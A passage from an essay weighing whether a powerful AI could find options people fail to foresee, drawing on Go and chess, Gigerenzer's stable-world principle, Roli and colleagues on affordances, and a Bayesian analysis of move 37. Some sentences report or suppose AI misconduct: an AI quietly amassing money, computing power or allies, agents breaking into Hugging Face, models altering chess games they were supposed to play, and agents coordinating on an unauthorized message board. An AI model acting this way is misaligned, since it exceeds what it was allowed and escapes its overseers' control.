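This is an extrapolation, because the value of one pawn may not scale up to a queen. But Shin Jin-seo's two wins against KataGo with a two-stone handicap support the general point, since a modest head start let the best human player compete with a much stronger program.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* adds that some positions cannot be won, however intelligent the player. It also argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small errors grow, predictions become less precise, and numbers and resources count for more. The comment about "Real Life" predicts the opposite, because a larger space of options leaves more good ones undiscovered.

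Complexity can increase or reduce a stronger player's advantage. A larger Go board would give a strong player more chances to outplay a weak one, whereas adding dice would give the weak player more lucky wins. The world has both more possible actions and more chance than Go, so we can't tell how much intelligence helps from the number of possible actions alone.

Sanders's argument is about limits on what an AI could achieve, but the fourth step of the inference concerns only whether its actions would be foreseen. A burglar bound by the laws of physics can still get in through a window the owner forgot. The chess handicap also assumes that a player must begin with the material it is given, whereas an agent in the world might gather money, computing power or allies before anyone knows a contest has begun. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves accept that artificial general intelligence could threaten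 humanity's existence.

Another commenter on Sanders's post argues that it generalises from the wrong game. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never surprises anyone, AlphaZero surprised chess players a little, and Go programs overturned parts of opening theory. For example, they play early 3-3 invasions, which people had thought were bad. The commenter's argument implies that if surprises grow with the complexity of the game, those in the real world should be larger still.

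Three games are little evidence that richer games lead AIs to more surprising strategies, and the games differ in more than richness. Part of the difference in surprise reflects how much chess players had already learned from earlier engines. Extending the trend beyond Go also means leaving behind the exact rules and automatic scores that all three games share.

### The stable-world principle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks those shared conditions explain why AI succeeds in games. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) describes a "small world" as a situation in which people know all possible future states and their consequences. In a large world, they know these imperfectly or can't know them, because the situation changes in unexpected ways. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess and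 Go. He thinks human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty.

His main illustration is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many people were visiting doctors for flu. Its engineers analysed 50 million search terms and selected 45. The system had learned to associate flu with winter, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, it underestimated visits for months. The engineers then expanded it to about 160 variables, after which it overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Between 2007 and 2015, a rule that repeated the latest known figure had an average error of 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Google's system.

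This comparison is a good reason not to assume that more data and a larger model will handle any problem, but it does not show that complex methods fail whenever the world is unstable. In a later contest that Gigerenzer describes, several complex models did not beat the simple rule at predicting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also accepts that prediction has real limits, yet concludes that AI might master domains that are currently too hard for people.

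The border between small and large worlds has also moved. Gigerenzer reports that the statistician Leonard Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the mathematics of small worlds to planning a picnic or playing chess. Chess counted as too large because nobody could work through all its possibilities, but programs now beat every human player without doing so. A picnic differs from chess because calculation cannot reveal who will bring a dog. Still, learned judgement has proved useful well beyond the cases that people can calculate in full.

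*Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* argues that common ways of using AI in medicine assume a stable world and a task with a single best answer. But a diagnosis often relies on incomplete information, and patients may want different things from the same treatment. A program's skill at Go is weak evidence of how well it would handle either problem.

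Gigerenzer's principle therefore weakens the third premise but doesn't refute the conclusion. The principle is about which methods work best, and an AI can do something nobody expected in an unstable situation without being the best decision-maker there. The computer-using agents that broke into Hugging Face are a mixed test. Nobody had listed their options, but computers respond more consistently than epidemics do, and an attempted break-in usually gives quick feedback.

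### Uses that nobody can list

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a much stronger claim. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they argue that no algorithm can do what a person does when using an object in a new way. They use "affordances" to mean the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present.

A car's engine block can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how many uses it has, or deduce one use from another. Its weight makes it a good paperweight, but that doesn't show that its corners will break a coconut.

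Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm operates deductively on an ontology, the stock of objects, properties and relations that its designers defined, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, like Lego bricks, but a person can also cut the bricks up and tape them together. They say an algorithm can't find new uses because these are not in the ontology and don't follow from it. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible in any system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

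They extend the argument to robots. Suppose a robot must open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it couldn't know that this discovery mattered and that pushing the block to the left did not. If the solution takes several such steps, the robot has no rising score to guide its search and depends on luck.

Their argument assumes that if nobody can write a complete list of uses, a program can't produce a use that is missing from the list. This doesn't follow, since a program can write sentences that nobody listed. A list of every possible short text would include every short description of a use for an engine block, but almost all its entries would be nonsense. The difficulty is therefore to recognise which options are worth trying. The robot example illustrates this difficulty well, but it doesn't show that an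 algorithm can't overcome it.

The argument also relies too heavily on the word "implicitly". The designers of hide-and-seek defined pushing and grabbing but did not know that agents could ride on boxes. If box surfing was implicit in the simulator, then a person's use of an engine block is equally implicit in muscles and physics. If it wasn't, an algorithm found an option outside its ontology. The circuit that picked up radio waves is an even bigger problem for Roli and colleagues, because no simulator contained those waves.

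Roli and colleagues could answer that people supplied the score in both experiments. Their deeper argument starts from the fact that living things build and repair themselves, so some outcomes are good or bad for them. They argue that only such beings have goals of their own, and that without goals nothing can count as an opportunity. Jaeger developed this contrast between living things and AI in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). On a Brain Inspired podcast in July 2026, he still defended a fundamental difference between the two when he discussed the ability to judge which problems are relevant.

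Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's trained weights are such a history. This is a good answer about memory, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the model.

Agents' behaviour since 2022 is stronger evidence against the practical prediction than against the philosophy. Language models have altered chess games they were supposed to play, and agents have coordinated on an unauthorized message board. They used the things around them in ways their developers had not intended, which would be impossible under a strict reading of the 2022 argument. Roli and colleagues could reply that the models' training text already described similar tricks. This reply has some force for hacking, which is well documented.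 But even if they are right, a program can apply a described use to an object or setting for which nobody had listed it, and much human improvisation works the same way.

A coconut and an engine block would now make a poor test because the published paper contains the answer. A better test would give a robot newly made objects and a goal that no existing text describes, then compare it with people who had never seen the objects either. Even a robot that did well would be pursuing a goal that someone gave it, so Jaeger could keep his account of what a true agent is. But that account would not reassure the people who had to anticipate the robot's actions.

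### Move 37 as a likelihood ratio

Roli and colleagues also reply to people who cite surprising chess moves. They say a chess program may go beyond what its opponent can calculate, but its behaviour still follows from the rules and the program. This argument doesn't depend on their views about life, and it can be stated more exactly using probability theory.

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that AlphaGo's method could invent good actions where nobody has listed the options, and let $E$ be the observation of move 37. Bayes' rule says how the odds should change:

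$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. AlphaGo could output only legal moves. A method that worked only when given a fixed list of options, exact consequences and an automatic score could find move 37 nearly as easily as one that could also invent in other settings, so the ratio must be close to 1.

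Suppose someone gives $H$ a probability of 20 per cent before the game. They think a good move that shocks the experts has a 66 per cent chance of appearing during the match if $H$ is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio of these two chances is 1.1. The table compares this with an observation that is five times as likely if $H$ is true. All these figures are invented for illustration.

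| Likelihood ratio | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.275 | about 22% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | about 56% |

More examples of brilliant moves would add little support for $H$. It would take 15 independent observations with a ratio of 1.1 to raise the probability of $H$ from 20 per cent to just over 50. Moves by the same program are far from independent, because after seeing a few brilliant ones, observers expect more whether or not $H$ is true. For an observation to have a ratio of 5, it has to be unlikely for a system that depends on what the rules supply. The robot's success with unfamiliar objects might be such an observation.

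Someone might object that 1.1 is too low, because before 2016 many people doubted that a learning program could do more than imitate. For them, move 37 removed an obstacle to believing $H$ by showing that search and self-play can go beyond human examples within a game. But such a program might still fail without a list of options or a score, and a person who already accepted that search could go beyond imitation should hardly have changed their view of $H$.

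Move 37 is much stronger evidence for a different claim, that experts' shared judgement can be far from the best play. If professionals' judgement of which moves to dismiss had been nearly perfect, a move that broke one of their oldest rules would very probably have been bad. Suppose the chance of seeing such a move and having a far stronger engine later approve it is 2 per cent if their judgement was nearly perfect and 50 per cent if it had large gaps. The evidence is then 25 times as likely if there were large gaps, which raises the probability of large gaps from, say, 20 per cent to about 86 per cent.

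This conclusion applies only to the option that the experts dismissed, because KataGo rates some conventional moves in the same position about as highly. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol is better evidence of how far human play as a whole was from the best.

A commentary on AlphaGo from the Future of Life Institute advises observers to presume that a person who disagrees with AlphaGo about a move is wrong, just as they should distrust anyone who claims to see an exploitable pattern in share prices. This presumption is sensible, but Lee's fourth game and the attacks on KataGo show that it has exceptions.

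Expert judgement may well have larger gaps outside Go. Go players had clear results, complete records and centuries of practice, and they still dismissed a good move. Town planners and generals get slower and more ambiguous feedback, so they have probably overlooked good options too, which makes it more plausible that an inventive AI would have something to find. But the same poor feedback would make it harder for the AI to recognise those options.
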